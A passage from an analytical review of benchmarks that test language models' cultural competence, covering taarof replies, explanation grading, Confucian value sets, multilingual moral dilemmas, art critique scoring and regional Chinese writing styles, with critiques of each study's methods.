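The fullest prompt also had a drawback. In the original request for more time, the employee explains that a colleague's dashboard is out of date. The translation adds a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly", although the employee never said that she was at fault. This kind of self-criticism is conventional in Japanese and makes the request easier to grant. A Japanese supervisor may well discount the phrase, as an Iranian passenger discounts the driver's offer, but if the email were later translated back into English for someone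 else, the phrase could be read as an admission.

### Grading the explanation as well

The judge in TaarofBench grades only the reply, so it cannot penalise GPT-4o for declining lunch for the wrong reason. Thick evaluation is meant to catch such cases by grading a model's explanation as well as its answer. *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) compared it with thin evaluation for ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, on four benchmarks. In the thin version, a model only labelled behaviour as acceptable or not. In the thick version, it also explained its label in a few sentences, and GPT-5 graded the explanation.

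Each benchmark had its own measure for explanations. NormAd contains short stories set in 75 countries. It measures coverage, which is whether an explanation includes every essential element of the relevant norm. Coverage scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.55. For the shared lunch, the explanation "it is polite to decline food" would lack coverage because it omits that the refusal is only a first step.

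SpecNorm contains 3,766 scenarios about ethnic, religious, regional and other groups. It measures specificity, which is whether an explanation gives the group's own norm rather than a broader one. For example, a model would fail if it explained what Iranians in general do when the scenario concerned Baluchis. Specificity scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.58. Models did better at explaining what cultural symbols mean (0.54 to 0.79). Their scores for coherently connecting a person, a situation and a norm ranged from 0.30 to 0.81.

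Vo and Koyejo conclude that thin evaluation systematically overestimates cultural competence, but one of their results seems to conflict with this. They scored the labels with two versions of F1, a measure that combines how many cases of a label a model finds with how often it is right when it uses that label. The micro version counts every case equally. The macro version calculates F1 for each label and averages the results, so rare labels count as much as common ones. About 65% of the correct answers in SpecNorm are "yes". A model that always answered yes would get 0.65 on the micro version but only 0.39 on the macro version, so the macro version is better at revealing a tendency to answer yes.

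On the micro version, models usually scored higher in the thin setting. On the macro version, which is harder to score well on by guessing the common answer, they averaged 0.67 in the thin setting and 0.74 in the thick setting, where they also had to explain their answers.

The claim about overestimation must therefore rest on the contrast between labels and explanations. Vo and Koyejo report that models with 75–82% accuracy often gave fluent but culturally inappropriate explanations. This supports a more modest conclusion, that a correct label is poor evidence that a model can state the norm behind it. But the label and explanation scores aren't on the same scale. The judge was told to accept an explanation for coverage only if it preserved the action, its scope, any qualifications and the cultural context. Many people who know a norm well would leave something out, as an Iranian who declines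 the lunch perfectly might if she said only that she was being polite.

A model's explanation may also not have affected its answer. In the thick version of NormAd, the prompt asks for the label first and the explanation second. A model produces text in order, so unless it reasons beforehand, the explanation can't have influenced the label. The better macro scores may therefore be due more to the wording of the prompts than to any reasoning in the explanations.

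Three annotators checked 400 of the responses. They agreed most on the meaning of symbols (0.79) and least on specificity (0.65), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-5's scores correlated fairly well with theirs (0.72 to 0.81), but there were 78 cases of strong disagreement. Of these, 24% involved confusing length with logical consistency and 38% involved fine distinctions between subgroups, so the grading is least reliable for minority groups.

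Vo and Koyejo also describe the four measures as independent skills. Since they applied each measure to a different benchmark, some of the differences may come from the benchmarks.

### Confucian virtues as general values

Many rules of etiquette can be written down as expected responses. Virtues such as ren are harder to test this way, and researchers sometimes replace them with more general values that already have definitions. For example, *PICACO* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find an instruction that makes a model express several values at once, without further training. One of the sets of values it tests, called Confucianism, consists of benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, which are four of the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of basic human values.

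The four values were derived from the Five Constants, the core virtues of Confucian ethics. Ren became benevolence, yi (roughly rightness) became conformity, and li (ritual propriety) became tradition. Zhi (wisdom) and xin (trustworthiness) together became security.

Schwartz's value of benevolence is the closest match to ren. He defines it as preserving and enhancing the welfare of people with whom one is in frequent contact, which fits the Confucian emphasis on family. But in Confucius's wider sense of the word, ren isn't one value among four, because someone who lacked yi could hardly have ren.

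The match between yi and conformity is much worse. Jiang and colleagues themselves say that yi takes insight and a balanced understanding of the situation, not just an ability to follow rules. Schwartz's conformity means restraining actions that are likely to upset others or violate social expectations. If a minister receives an order that would ruin a village, conformity is a reason to carry it out, but yi may require him to object.

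Treating li as Schwartz's value of tradition leaves out the particular conduct that li requires. Schwartz defines tradition as respect for the customs of one's own culture or religion, whatever they are, so a Catholic at Mass and an Iranian declining tea both express it. A model could score highly on tradition without knowing how a Confucian son should mourn his father. Treating wisdom and trustworthiness as security leaves out almost all of their meaning, since a curfew may make a city secure even if its rulers are foolish and nobody trusts them.

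The way these values are combined is another loss. PICACO looks for the instruction that maximises

Σ I(vₖ; y | x) − I(V; y | x),

where x is the user's question, y is the model's reply, each vₖ is one of the values, V is the whole set, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The sum favours replies that reveal a lot about each value, and the subtracted term is meant to reduce conflict and redundancy among the values. In practice, the method uses a model to score how well replies conform to each value and penalises replies that copy superficial details from its example texts. Nothing in the formula represents when one value should give way to another.

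A reply to the case of the father who steals a sheep could praise family loyalty, respect for the law, ancestral custom and social harmony, and so do well on all four values, without saying whether the son should report his father. Confucius said the son should conceal the theft, and that answer shows more about his idea of uprightness than a list of values could.

Jiang and colleagues aimed to balance several values, and Confucianism was one of five sets of values they used to test the method. Defining Confucianism by general values let them compare it with "modern liberalism", which they built from other values in the same theory. But a high score for Confucianism means only that replies express four general values. The questions weren't especially Confucian either. One source was 300 dilemmas that readers sent to the ethics column of *The New York Times Magazine*.

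A scenario test could examine these virtues more closely without assuming that every Confucian would reach the same verdict. Researchers could keep the theft the same and change the thief from the son's father to a stranger, then to his employer. Confucians might disagree about whether the son should report his father, but they would agree that the relationship matters. The response of a model guided by their idea of uprightness should therefore change with the relationship, but not with whether the stolen animal was a sheep or a goat.

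### Moral dilemmas in several languages

Studies of moral dilemmas are broader than tests of a single virtue, but they often use the language of the prompt as a proxy for culture. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models in six languages, and its current version includes models from 2026, such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. On one benchmark, UniMoral, the models' F1 scores were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Translation can't explain these results, because speakers of each language supplied the benchmark's answers. Even on dilemmas from a Chinese benchmark, the models scored slightly higher in Russian (0.51) than in Chinese.

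Using the local language brought models much closer to native speakers with taarof, but it clearly didn't with these dilemmas. One likely reason is that a model must follow and weigh a story to judge a dilemma, and open models may do this less well in Hindi than in English. Knowing how Hindi speakers talk doesn't help much with that. Some groups of speakers may also have been more divided, which would make the majority's answer harder to predict.

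The models' moral reasoning seemed to vary less across languages than their verdicts did. Farid and colleagues had another model classify the explanations given by Qwen3.5-27B, which had the best average score. Utilitarian reasons, which judge an act by its consequences, were the most common in every language except Hindi, where reasons based on duty came first. The Chinese explanations did not clearly emphasize harmony or the collective. An expert checked only 40 of the classifications, all for English or Hindi explanations, so the finding about Chinese is less certain.

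To make dilemmas fit each culture better, *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) adapted 345 long English scenarios for speakers of Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish, discarding some that didn't suit a culture. A model made the changes and native speakers corrected them. In the Korean version, for example, Amazon might become Naver, a Korean company. Each scenario comes with descriptions of characters, and the model being tested has to say whether an action is acceptable from a character's point of view.

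One scenario is about an American fire chief who let his crew take wood from trees they had cut down. The character cares about both ethical conduct in public service and forgiving honest mistakes, so the correct answer to whether punishing the chief is acceptable is "ambiguous". The description determines the answer, so nobody has to decide what a whole culture thinks. But this also means the task tests whether a model can apply values given in the prompt, so a model could do well on the Korean version without knowing anything about Korean values.

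Lee and colleagues also gave models a list of 37 "grounds" for moral reasoning, such as deontology, and measured which ones improved a small model's answers in each language. Contractarianism helped in Korean and Chinese, which they take to reflect Confucian values. This interpretation is strained, because contractarians base moral obligations on agreement, whereas in Confucianism a son owes his father respect without having agreed to it. In Spanish, the most helpful ground was authority based on relationships, which the researchers connect with the importance of family in Latin cultures. If that ground had come first in Korean, it would have seemed more Confucian than contractarianism does.

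Another of their results counts against the cultural interpretation. Training the model on Chinese dilemmas raised its Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training on Korean dilemmas lowered its Chinese score by 0.4. Training on either Korean or Hindi, which share a basic word order, raised the score in the other by 2.1 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that linguistic rather than cultural similarity drives this transfer.

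### Who sets the right answer

The expected responses in TaarofBench come from written sources. Native speakers failed to give the expected response in 18.2% of the scenarios that call for taarof, although *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* describes taarof as "immediately obvious" to any child raised in Iran. Some of these replies may have been careless, but others probably reflect real disagreement.

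The agreement figures support this. The native speakers agreed with one another 88.5% of the time and gave the expected response about 84.5% of the time across both types of scenario. If agreement here means that their replies would receive the same verdict, then in at least a few scenarios most native speakers must have given a reply that the benchmark counts as wrong, because they agreed with one another more often than with the benchmark. The non-Iranians agreed among themselves as often as the heritage speakers did (76.4%), although they gave the expected response much less often. This suggests that they were following shared norms of their own rather than guessing.

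A written expectation may describe careful, conventional behaviour that some Iranians no longer follow. Two close friends in Tehran might share lunch without any refusal, and neither would think the other had made a mistake. A model that accepts the food is marked wrong whether it is behaving like these friends or has missed the ritual.

Tenzer and colleagues asked native speakers for ratings, which avoids the need for a single right answer. But an average score near 6 could mean that everybody found an email good, or that most people found it excellent and a few found it grovelling. Ratings also depend on who gives them. Of the 50 raters, 41 were women, and the average age was 44. Younger employees might prefer less formal emails.

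People still have to decide whose norms count when a model does the judging. GPT-4 only compared replies with expectations that people had written, so any mistake in an expectation carried over into the scores. GPT-4's own errors, at about 6%, are far too few to explain the gap of 40 points or more between the models and native speakers. But they make small differences between models hard to interpret, such as the difference between the lowest and highest overall scores, 52.0% and 56.2%.

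Researchers could reduce these problems by having more native speakers answer every scenario. If nearly all of them agree, a model that answers differently is probably wrong. When they are divided, it would be fairer to test whether the model gives a reply that some of them would give, and whether it can predict that they disagree. An assistant that can predict where speakers agree and disagree could tell the traveller that her driver almost certainly expects to be paid, and warn a visitor in the office that some colleagues really do want to share their lunch.

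## Interpreting art with a tradition's own concepts

Researchers can test a model's taarof by comparing its reply with an expected one, but there is no single correct response to a painting. To test aesthetic concepts, they show an artwork to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, and ask for a short critique. A good critique uses the tradition's own concepts, such as yijing for a Chinese landscape or rasa for an Indian miniature, and connects them with what is in the picture. The main difficulty is distinguishing a critique that applies a concept from one that only mentions it, because a model that can only define yijing can still use the word.

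### Five layers of a plum-blossom painting

*VULCA-BENCH* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 7,410 artworks, each with a critique that specialists wrote in Chinese and English. It covers eight traditions: Western, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Islamic and Indian art, Buddhist murals, and Russian and European court art from the Hermitage. Western and Chinese works make up 82% of the artworks.

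For each tradition, the researchers listed 25 to 30 "dimensions", or topics that a critique might address, 225 in all. The Japanese list includes wabi-sabi, and the Indian list includes rasa. They sorted these dimensions into five layers, adapting a scheme by the art historian Erwin Panofsky, who distinguished three tasks: recognising what a picture shows, identifying its conventional symbols, and interpreting its deeper meaning. Their main example is a Chinese ink painting of plum blossoms.

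1. Visual perception. The critic describes the lines and composition and sees that the flowers are plum blossoms.
2. Technical analysis. The critic recognises the ink-wash technique.
3. Cultural symbolism. Plum trees flower in late winter, so the blossoms stand for resilience against adversity.
4. Historical context. The critic places the painter in the tradition of the "Four Gentlemen" (plum, orchid, bamboo and chrysanthemum), which Chinese painters used as emblems of good character.
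5. Philosophical aesthetics. The critic considers the painting's yijing and its qiyun shengdong, or "spirit resonance". Qiyun shengdong is roughly the vitality of a work, and it is the first of six principles of painting that Xie He set out in about 550.

Symbolism and history, the third and fourth layers, are mostly matters of fact. Plum blossoms stand for resilience however well they are painted, so a model that has recognised the flower can supply the symbol from memory. Yijing can differ between two paintings of the same branch, so comparing it requires looking at both. The fifth layer therefore requires a kind of judgement that the third and fourth mostly don't, but the published results for models combine all three.

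### The drop in the upper layers

Yu and colleagues tested five models on 336 works, 48 from each tradition except the Hermitage set. The models wrote critiques in English, and a program searched them for each dimension's keywords and synonyms. The score is the share of dimensions found, so a critique with 21 of the 30 Chinese dimensions scores 70%.

| Model | Layers 1–2 | Layers 3–5 | Drop (points) |
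|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.2% | 58.1% | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.1% | 46.8% | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 85.6% | 54.3% | 31.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.3% | 48.2% | 36.1 |
| GLM-4V-Flash | 78.4% | 40.7% | 37.7 |

Yu and colleagues describe the drop as 25 to 40 points, but the smallest drop in their table is 31. They conclude that interpreting art is a qualitatively different ability from seeing what is in it.

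Some of the drop probably has other causes. The experts' own critiques covered at least 93% of the dimensions in the lower two layers but only 70–89% in the upper three, so a model that imitated them perfectly would also show a drop. Annotators agreed less about whether a critique addressed a given dimension in the upper layers, where Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) was 0.72, compared with 0.80 in the lower ones. The keyword search was also less reliable for the upper layers. It agreed with a second program, which compared meanings, in 81% of cases there and 94% in the lower layers.

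A separate experiment casts more serious doubt on the size of the drop. On Chinese and Western art alone, GPT-4o covered 99.8% of the dimensions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered all of them, so there can have been almost no drop. Yu and colleagues attribute these scores to better keyword lists for the two traditions. But they also report that GPT-4o scored only 63.5% on the full collection, which is 82% Chinese and Western art. If it had covered nearly everything in those works, its overall score would have been above 80%. The prompts or the scoring must have differed in some other way, and the size of the drop evidently depends on such details.

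### Naming yijing and applying it

A keyword search gives a model credit for naming a concept, whether or not the model has applied it. Under the researchers' own stricter definition, a critique that covers yijing should discuss mood or atmosphere beyond literal description, not just mention the term.

In one of the errors they found, GPT-4o wrote that a Song dynasty landscape scroll embodies *qiyun shengdong*, then that its brushwork reflects the Six Principles, "particularly *qiyun shengdong*". It never explained what in the painting gave that impression. An expert who corrected the critique pointed to layers of mist that suggest distance, changes of rhythm in the brushwork, and areas left empty.

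The other two kinds of error are mistakes of fact. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called a Dutch market scene from the 1560s a vanitas, a reminder of death typical of the following century, when the painting celebrates prosperity. Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook a Persian miniature for a Mughal one with Hindu elements, although it contains no Hindu deities. Critiques with these mistakes could still score well because the program gives credit for discussing symbolism and period without checking whether the claims are right.

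The researchers tested whether their measure is easy to cheat. Text stuffed with keywords covered only 31% of the dimensions, which they take as a sign that the measure is hard to cheat. But a fluent critique with one empty sentence about each topic is a more likely problem than a crude list of terms. GPT-4o's critiques averaged 312 words, so one of that length covering all 30 Chinese dimensions would have about ten words for each.

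When Yu and colleagues put three expert critiques in the prompt as examples, GPT-4o's coverage of Chinese and Western art fell from 99.8% to 84.3%, and DeepSeek-VL2's fell from 98.5% to 57.8%. The researchers suggest that the examples distracted the models or led them to copy the format. The models may also have started to write more like experts, who are more selective, and lost marks for leaving things out.

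### Replacing keywords with a judge

A companion study, *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), had 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, write critiques of 294 works from six traditions. Claude Opus 4.5 compared each critique with an expert's and scored it from 1 to 5 on coverage, alignment (roughly, use of culturally appropriate terms), depth, factual accuracy and quality of writing.

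A judge can penalise a critique that names a concept without applying it to the painting. One critique of *Farewell at Jingjiang*, by the Ming painter Shen Zhou, calls the composition reasonable, the brushwork exquisite and the "overall artistic conception" profound. "Artistic conception" is a common translation of yijing, but these remarks would fit almost any Chinese landscape, and the critique scored 2.45. A critique of a landscape album by Wang Jian, which names the particular strokes that give the rocks their texture and places them in an older tradition, scored 4.80. Even so, the researchers credit the excerpt they print only with covering technique and history, not anything from the fifth layer.

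The keyword count and the judge hardly agreed about coverage. Their intraclass correlation was 0.02 (1 means identical scores and about 0 means no agreement). Yu and colleagues conclude that the two methods measure different things and that a single judge, adjusted to match human ratings, is more reliable.

The evidence for the judge's reliability is thin. Across 450 critiques that people had also scored, the keyword count correlated with the human scores at 0.53. The judge's overall score correlated with them at 0.45 on the 155 critiques that the researchers held back for testing. These are different kinds of correlation on different samples, but they don't suggest that the judge follows human opinion more closely than a keyword count does. Adjusting the judge's scores to the human ratings reduced its average error by only 1.7%.

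The scores also depend on which model is the judge. The researchers compared eight candidate judges, and the average scores they gave ranged from 3.42 (Claude Opus 4.5) to 4.52 (GPT-4o). This 1.10-point range is nearly as wide as the 1.26-point gap between the best and worst of the 15 models tested.

People also found these critiques hard to score. Weighted kappa between human raters was 0.54 for coverage and quality of writing, but 0.35 for alignment, depth and accuracy. We can't compare these figures directly with the 0.72 from the original benchmark, because rating on a scale is harder than answering yes or no. Still, experts probably agree more easily that a critique discusses yijing than that it does so well.

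The judge's scores varied most between models on depth and least on quality of writing, so fluent prose was a poor guide to performance on the other criteria. For the four best models, accuracy had the lowest average score of any criterion. Qwen3-VL-235B, for example, averaged 4.41 for depth but 3.33 for accuracy. An interpretation can apparently seem deep to the judge and still contain factual errors about the work.

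### Why Western art scored higher

Critiques of Western art scored 0.39 points higher on average than critiques of Chinese art, and they scored higher for 13 of the 15 models. Chinese works in the sample are more often landscapes, but the gap was about the same (0.40) when the researchers compared only landscapes.

They also checked whether the judge favoured Western art. For 50 critiques by GPT-4o, they removed the culture label from the judge's prompt, and the gap grew slightly, from 0.54 to 0.61. This is a weak check, because a critique that mentions Shen Zhou or a Chinese brushstroke still reveals where the painting comes from.

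Fame may account for part of the gap. Each model's prompt included the work's title, artist and culture, and an instruction to cover all five layers. A critique of Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* scored 4.95, partly for interpreting the two hands that don't quite touch as a symbol of life not yet fully awake. So many people have written about those hands that a model could produce this interpretation from the title alone. A critique of another Western work, *Springtime* by the much less famous Scottish painter E. A. Hornel, scored 3.35 and failed to connect him with the Glasgow School.

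Two examples prove little, but researchers could test the idea by comparing Chinese and Western works that critics have written about to a similar extent. They could also run the same prompts with no image, or with the wrong one. If the critiques scored nearly as well, the models would have been relying on the title rather than the image.

### Writing as a particular critic

Yu, Ruiz-Dolz and Yi (2025), in *A Structured Framework for Evaluating and Enhancing Interpretive Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, had earlier tried to improve models' critiques by giving them the persona of a critic. They collected 163 commentaries by art historians on the *Twelve Months*, a series of Qing court paintings by Giuseppe Castiglione that combines Chinese and Western traditions. Without a persona, the four models they tested tended to write generic or technical critiques that rarely resembled the experts'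 more complex ones.

The researchers then told the models to write as one of eight critics. They included Su Shi and Guo Xi, who wrote about painting in eleventh-century China; the Victorian critic John Ruskin; and Mama Zola, an invented Senegalese oral historian and textile artist. In some conditions the models also received notes on Chinese painting that explain yijing and qiyun shengdong.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, got the best result when it wrote as Mama Zola with the notes, scoring 9.2 out of 10, the same as the experts' average. Its score for understanding Chinese painting apparently rose by 2.4 points as Mama Zola, but only 1.5 as Su Shi and 1.2 as Guo Xi. This is strange, because Mama Zola's description concerns community, ritual and craft in West Africa. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues list her among the personas with a Chinese cultural background. Llama 3.1 8B instead lost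 0.4 points as Mama Zola and gained 0.7 as Su Shi.

Much of the analysis relies on a classifier that estimated how well each of 38 labels completed the sentence "This text is about..." for each commentary. The experts' commentaries scored 0.09 for "clear logic" and 0.40 for "profound insight", while those by Qwen with a persona scored 0.61 for insight. These scores are poor measures of either quality, because logical or insightful commentaries are seldom about logic or insight.

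The scores for artistic conception (yijing) have a similar problem. The experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 0.60, and Qwen scored 0.89. Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts only text and presumably worked from written notes on the paintings, scored 0.59. It can't have seen yijing in the paintings, yet it scored about the same as the experts, so these scores can't be used to determine which of the other models saw it.

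A persona may still be useful, for instance to a museum that wants to offer visitors several points of view. But if a model discusses a painting in Su Shi's terms after reading a description of him, this shows only that it can portray him on request. The notes weaken the evidence further because they supply the concepts that the critique should contain.

### People judging pictures of their own cultures

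Researchers can avoid both keywords and model judges by asking members of the culture to evaluate the output. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, did this with AI-generated images instead of critiques. Thirty-seven people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka wrote prompts about their own surroundings, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. They commented on the images individually and then discussed them in workshops of about four hours.

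Some of the participants' objections were about plain errors. The model couldn't draw the Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest structure, and a fixed score could easily record that failure. Others were about things that were missing, such as beaches in pictures of an island. Participants also noticed details that belonged to the wrong group, such as a sari from another region.

A fixed score would be most likely to miss objections about how the parts of an image fitted together and what they implied. One image showed women wearing jewellery at a press club in Pakistan. A participant explained that women go there to protest, but these looked as if they had come for a picnic. The women, the jewellery and the building could all have been accurate, so a score for correct objects might have been perfect. In other images, every Pakistani man had a beard. Many Pakistani men do, but participants thought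 that showing only bearded men repeated a Western stereotype.

Participants often struggled to explain what was wrong with an image and said things like "there's a vibe". This fits Sibley's view that we cannot state the conditions for applying aesthetic terms. This difficulty is a problem for any list of dimensions, because a list can only include what somebody has put into words.

Participants also disagreed with each other. Some Pakistani participants objected that the images always showed women in traditional clothes, which made the country look backward, while others replied that most women in a bazaar do dress like that. An average rating would have hidden this disagreement. The discussions also taught people about their own country. Participants from different parts of Pakistan described quite different celebrations of the festival of Nauroz, and another participant had never heard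 of it being celebrated in Lahore or Karachi.

Qadri and colleagues showed what people notice in the images, but they didn't score the same images with a standard benchmark, so we don't know how often a benchmark would miss it. Their method would also need different participants for art criticism. People who live in Lahore can judge a picture of its bazaar, but most people in Beijing would need training to judge the yijing of a Song scroll. A suitable panel would be practised viewers who look at the scroll together and discuss the model's critique. When raters work alone and disagree about a critique's depth, as they did in the companion study, we can't tell from their scores whether they disagree about the painting, the critique or the meaning of "depth".

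### What a good critique would prove

Suppose a model writes an excellent critique of a landscape scroll and attributes the scroll's yijing to a bank of mist and a stretch of empty silk. If the scroll is famous and the prompt names the painter, the critique shows little more than that the model has read widely. It would be better evidence if the scroll were unpublished and the prompt gave no information about it, because the model would have to find the mist and the empty silk itself.

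A comparison would be harder to fake. Researchers could show the model a master's landscape and a competent but lifeless copy with the same mountains, mist and empty space, and ask which has more yijing. They could also paint over the empty space and see whether the model's answer changes. If the model made the same choices as experienced viewers across many such pairs, it could recognize yijing in new works, which is a large part of having a good critical eye.

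It still wouldn't prove that the model perceives yijing as a viewer does. The model might detect the visible signs of yijing without imagining anything, much as Zemach's snob picks out delicate lines that he can't see as delicate.

A poor critique is also limited evidence of what a model can distinguish. Participants in Qadri and colleagues' study could tell that an image was wrong before they could say why, and a tea master with an excellent eye might write a dull paragraph about a bowl. Researchers should therefore also have the model choose or rank works without explaining its choices.

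Critics also write to help other people see. If museum visitors read the model's critique, looked at the scroll again and saw distance where they had seen only blank silk, the critique would have served that purpose whether or not the model had perceived anything. Researchers could test this by asking practised viewers whether a critique made them notice something they had missed.

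## Recognising and producing a culture's verbal style

Researchers can test the same language model on both recognising a verbal style and writing in it. These are separate abilities. A critic, for example, can write well about yijing without being able to paint. Some researchers use film titles and advertising slogans, where the style is a matter of local taste. Others use classical poetry, where explicit rules apply as well as taste, so they can score a poem's form separately from its quality.

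### Two titles for one film

*Sleepless in Seattle* (1993) has two official Chinese titles. The mainland one means "Sleepless Night in Seattle" and stays close to the English. The Hong Kong one means "The Sky of Destiny", which leaves out the city and the insomnia and suggests a romance. Both are good Chinese and name the same film, so the difference is mostly one of taste.

*Probing Cultural Awareness in LLMs* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces C4STYLI, a collection of 1,530 pairs of titles like these and 2,837 advertising slogans from the two places. Mainland writers use simplified characters and Hong Kong writers use traditional ones, but software can convert one script into the other, so a model can't rely on the script to identify where a text comes from.

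The researchers measured how freely the translators worked by translating the titles back into English and comparing their meaning with the originals. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the average difference was 0.62 for Hong Kong and 0.45 for the mainland. Hong Kong titles also tend to heighten emotion, as when *King Arthur* became "King Invincible". The slogans differ in a similar way. A mainland campaign against drink-driving told people not to drive if they drink and not to drink if they drive, while a Hong Kong one used a rhyme that means "Drink Drunk, Crash to Pieces".

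These are tendencies, and many texts don't follow them. *Mickey 17* is titled "Number 17" on the mainland and "Mickey 17" in Hong Kong, and nobody could reliably tell which is which from taste alone. The slogans also contain clues to their origin that converting the script doesn't remove. English makes up 12.4% of the words and word fragments in Hong Kong slogans, compared with 1.5% in mainland ones, and Hong Kong slogans often use Cantonese words.

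### Telling the styles apart

Wang and colleagues asked 18 models which place each text came from. For films, the models also received the English title and plot, and for slogans, the brand, product and year. Two people did the same task.

| | Film titles | Slogans |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 79.9% (Qwen2.5-72B) | 83.1% (Qwen2.5-32B) |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.5% | 81.9% |
| SenseChat-5-Cantonese | 62.3% | 58.6% |
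| People | 89.7% | 93.3% |

Although SenseChat specialises in Cantonese, it did surprisingly badly, scoring below most of the general models on titles and below all of them on slogans. It recognised every mainland slogan but only 16% of the Hong Kong ones, so it must have answered "mainland" nearly every time. That could reflect a bias towards that answer rather than ignorance of Cantonese. Gemma 3 12B showed a similar pattern on titles, recognising 99% of the mainland ones and 8% of the Hong Kong ones.

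The prompts explained that mainland translators tend to keep the original wording while Hong Kong translators rewrite it to suit the plot or mood, and that Hong Kong slogans are colloquial and full of puns. The task therefore tests whether a model can apply a description it has just read. This weakens one of the researchers' criticisms, that models reduce style to a contrast between literal and free translation. A model did mistake the Hong Kong title of *Ready Player One*, "Challenger 1", for a mainland one, but literalness was the first feature on the list it was given.

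Other mistakes are harder to excuse. The Hong Kong title of *Alpha* means "Taming the Wolf". One model called it a creative Hong Kong adaptation when the prompt was in simplified characters and a literal translation when the prompt was in traditional ones. The title and plot were the same in both cases, and the prompt had warned against judging by the writing system. All the models also misjudged a Hong Kong advertisement that used the language of military strategy to promote an investment fund. They classified its style as mainland grandeur, but Wang and colleagues see it as typical Hong Kong wit.

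Memory could also explain some correct answers. The titles came from Wikipedia and a public film database, so many may have been in a model's training data, and the human participants may have remembered some of the films. Someone who remembers "The Sky of Destiny" can say where that title was used without recognising the local style. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking translators from both places to title unreleased films.

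### Writing in each style

The same models then wrote titles and slogans for each place. A classifier, a small program trained on real examples, labelled each text with the region it most resembled. The models did well on film titles. The classifier assigned 93.6% of GPT-4.1's Hong Kong titles to Hong Kong, although its overall accuracy on titles was only 82.1%. GPT-4.1 may therefore have exaggerated the typical features of Hong Kong titles, making its imitations easier to recognise than real ones.

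Slogans were harder, with most scores between 45% and 65%, and the models that recognised them well didn't always write good ones. Qwen2.5-32B was the best at recognising slogans, but only 48.9% of its own Hong Kong slogans passed. Gemma 3 4B was 14 points worse at recognising them, yet 63.4% of its Hong Kong slogans passed. Qwen2.5-72B, however, was the best at recognising titles and also wrote convincing ones in both styles.

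For the film *Materialists*, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a literal title for the mainland and "A New York Love Dilemma" for Hong Kong, which fits the contrast between the two styles well. But its Hong Kong slogan for an insurance company promised to protect every family in Hong Kong. Wang and colleagues found that the model often named the place instead of making a joke, as a local copywriter would have done. A classifier might well accept such a slogan, because the place name is strong evidence of the intended audience.

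The researchers therefore also had people from both places judge samples from three of the models. The judges agreed fairly closely (0.78, where 1 is perfect). But they too were judging which place a text resembled, so a slogan with enough Cantonese in it would count as a success even if it was too dull for a Hong Kong agency to buy.

### What the probe relied on

Wang and colleagues also ran a four-step experiment on the internal states of one model, Qwen3-8B. These states are the long lists of numbers that the model computes as it reads a text. The experiment used a probe, which is a simple classifier that takes these states as its input.

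1. The researchers ran labelled texts from both places through the model and recorded its internal states.
2. They trained the probe to tell from these numbers whether a text came from Hong Kong or the mainland, leaving the model itself unchanged.
3. They gave the probe new texts and noted the probability it assigned to the correct place.
4. They shuffled the words and word fragments of each new text, which kept its vocabulary but destroyed its grammar, and measured the probability again.

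If the probe relied on structure, shuffling should have lowered the probability. For many mainland texts it fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0, but for Hong Kong texts it mostly stayed near 1 and sometimes rose. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model recognises Hong Kong style mainly from surface wording, and mainland style from a text's structure.

However, there is another explanation. The probe had only two possible answers, so anything that made a text look less like the mainland made it look more like Hong Kong. Mainland slogans tend to be formal and complete, and a shuffled sentence is neither. If the probe classified any disordered text as Hong Kong, shuffling would change the label of mainland texts but not of Hong Kong texts, which is what the researchers found. They could test this by shuffling texts from a third place, or by keeping the grammar of Hong Kong slogans and replacing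 the distinctive words.

Relying on wording can be reasonable, too. Cantonese particles and some English words help make a Hong Kong slogan sound local, and a reader in Kowloon relies on them too. It would be more worrying if the model had no other cues to use when a text lacked them, as in the investment fund example.

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can use a model's internal states to tell the two styles apart. It doesn't show that the model uses the same information when it answers a question or writes a slogan. To test that, researchers would have to change the internal states and see whether the output changed. The results for Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, also may not hold for larger ones.

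### Keeping the rules of a poem

A regular haiku has three lines of five, seven and five morae (short units of sound, close to syllables), a word that indicates the season, and a "cut" that divides the poem. A program can count morae and look up season words. Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, checked both in haiku by six models. GPT-5 met the two requirements 91.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 and LLM-JP, which has only 1.8 billion parameters, always met them. The method helped, because each model wrote line by line under strict length control. Evidently a model can satisfy these rules without being very good at poetry. The program didn't check the cut, which is harder to verify because it depends on how the parts of the poem relate to each other.

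Chinese *ci* poems are much stricter. A poet chooses a traditional tune pattern, which fixes the number of characters in every line, the rhymes, and which characters must have a "level" or an "oblique" tone. *CCiV* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on writing *ci* to 30 patterns. When the prompt gave only the name of the pattern and a theme, the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, got the line lengths exactly right in 61.7% of its poems. This rose to 80.3% when the researchers also accepted historical variants of the patterns, so many of the apparent mistakes were forms that Chinese poets had used.

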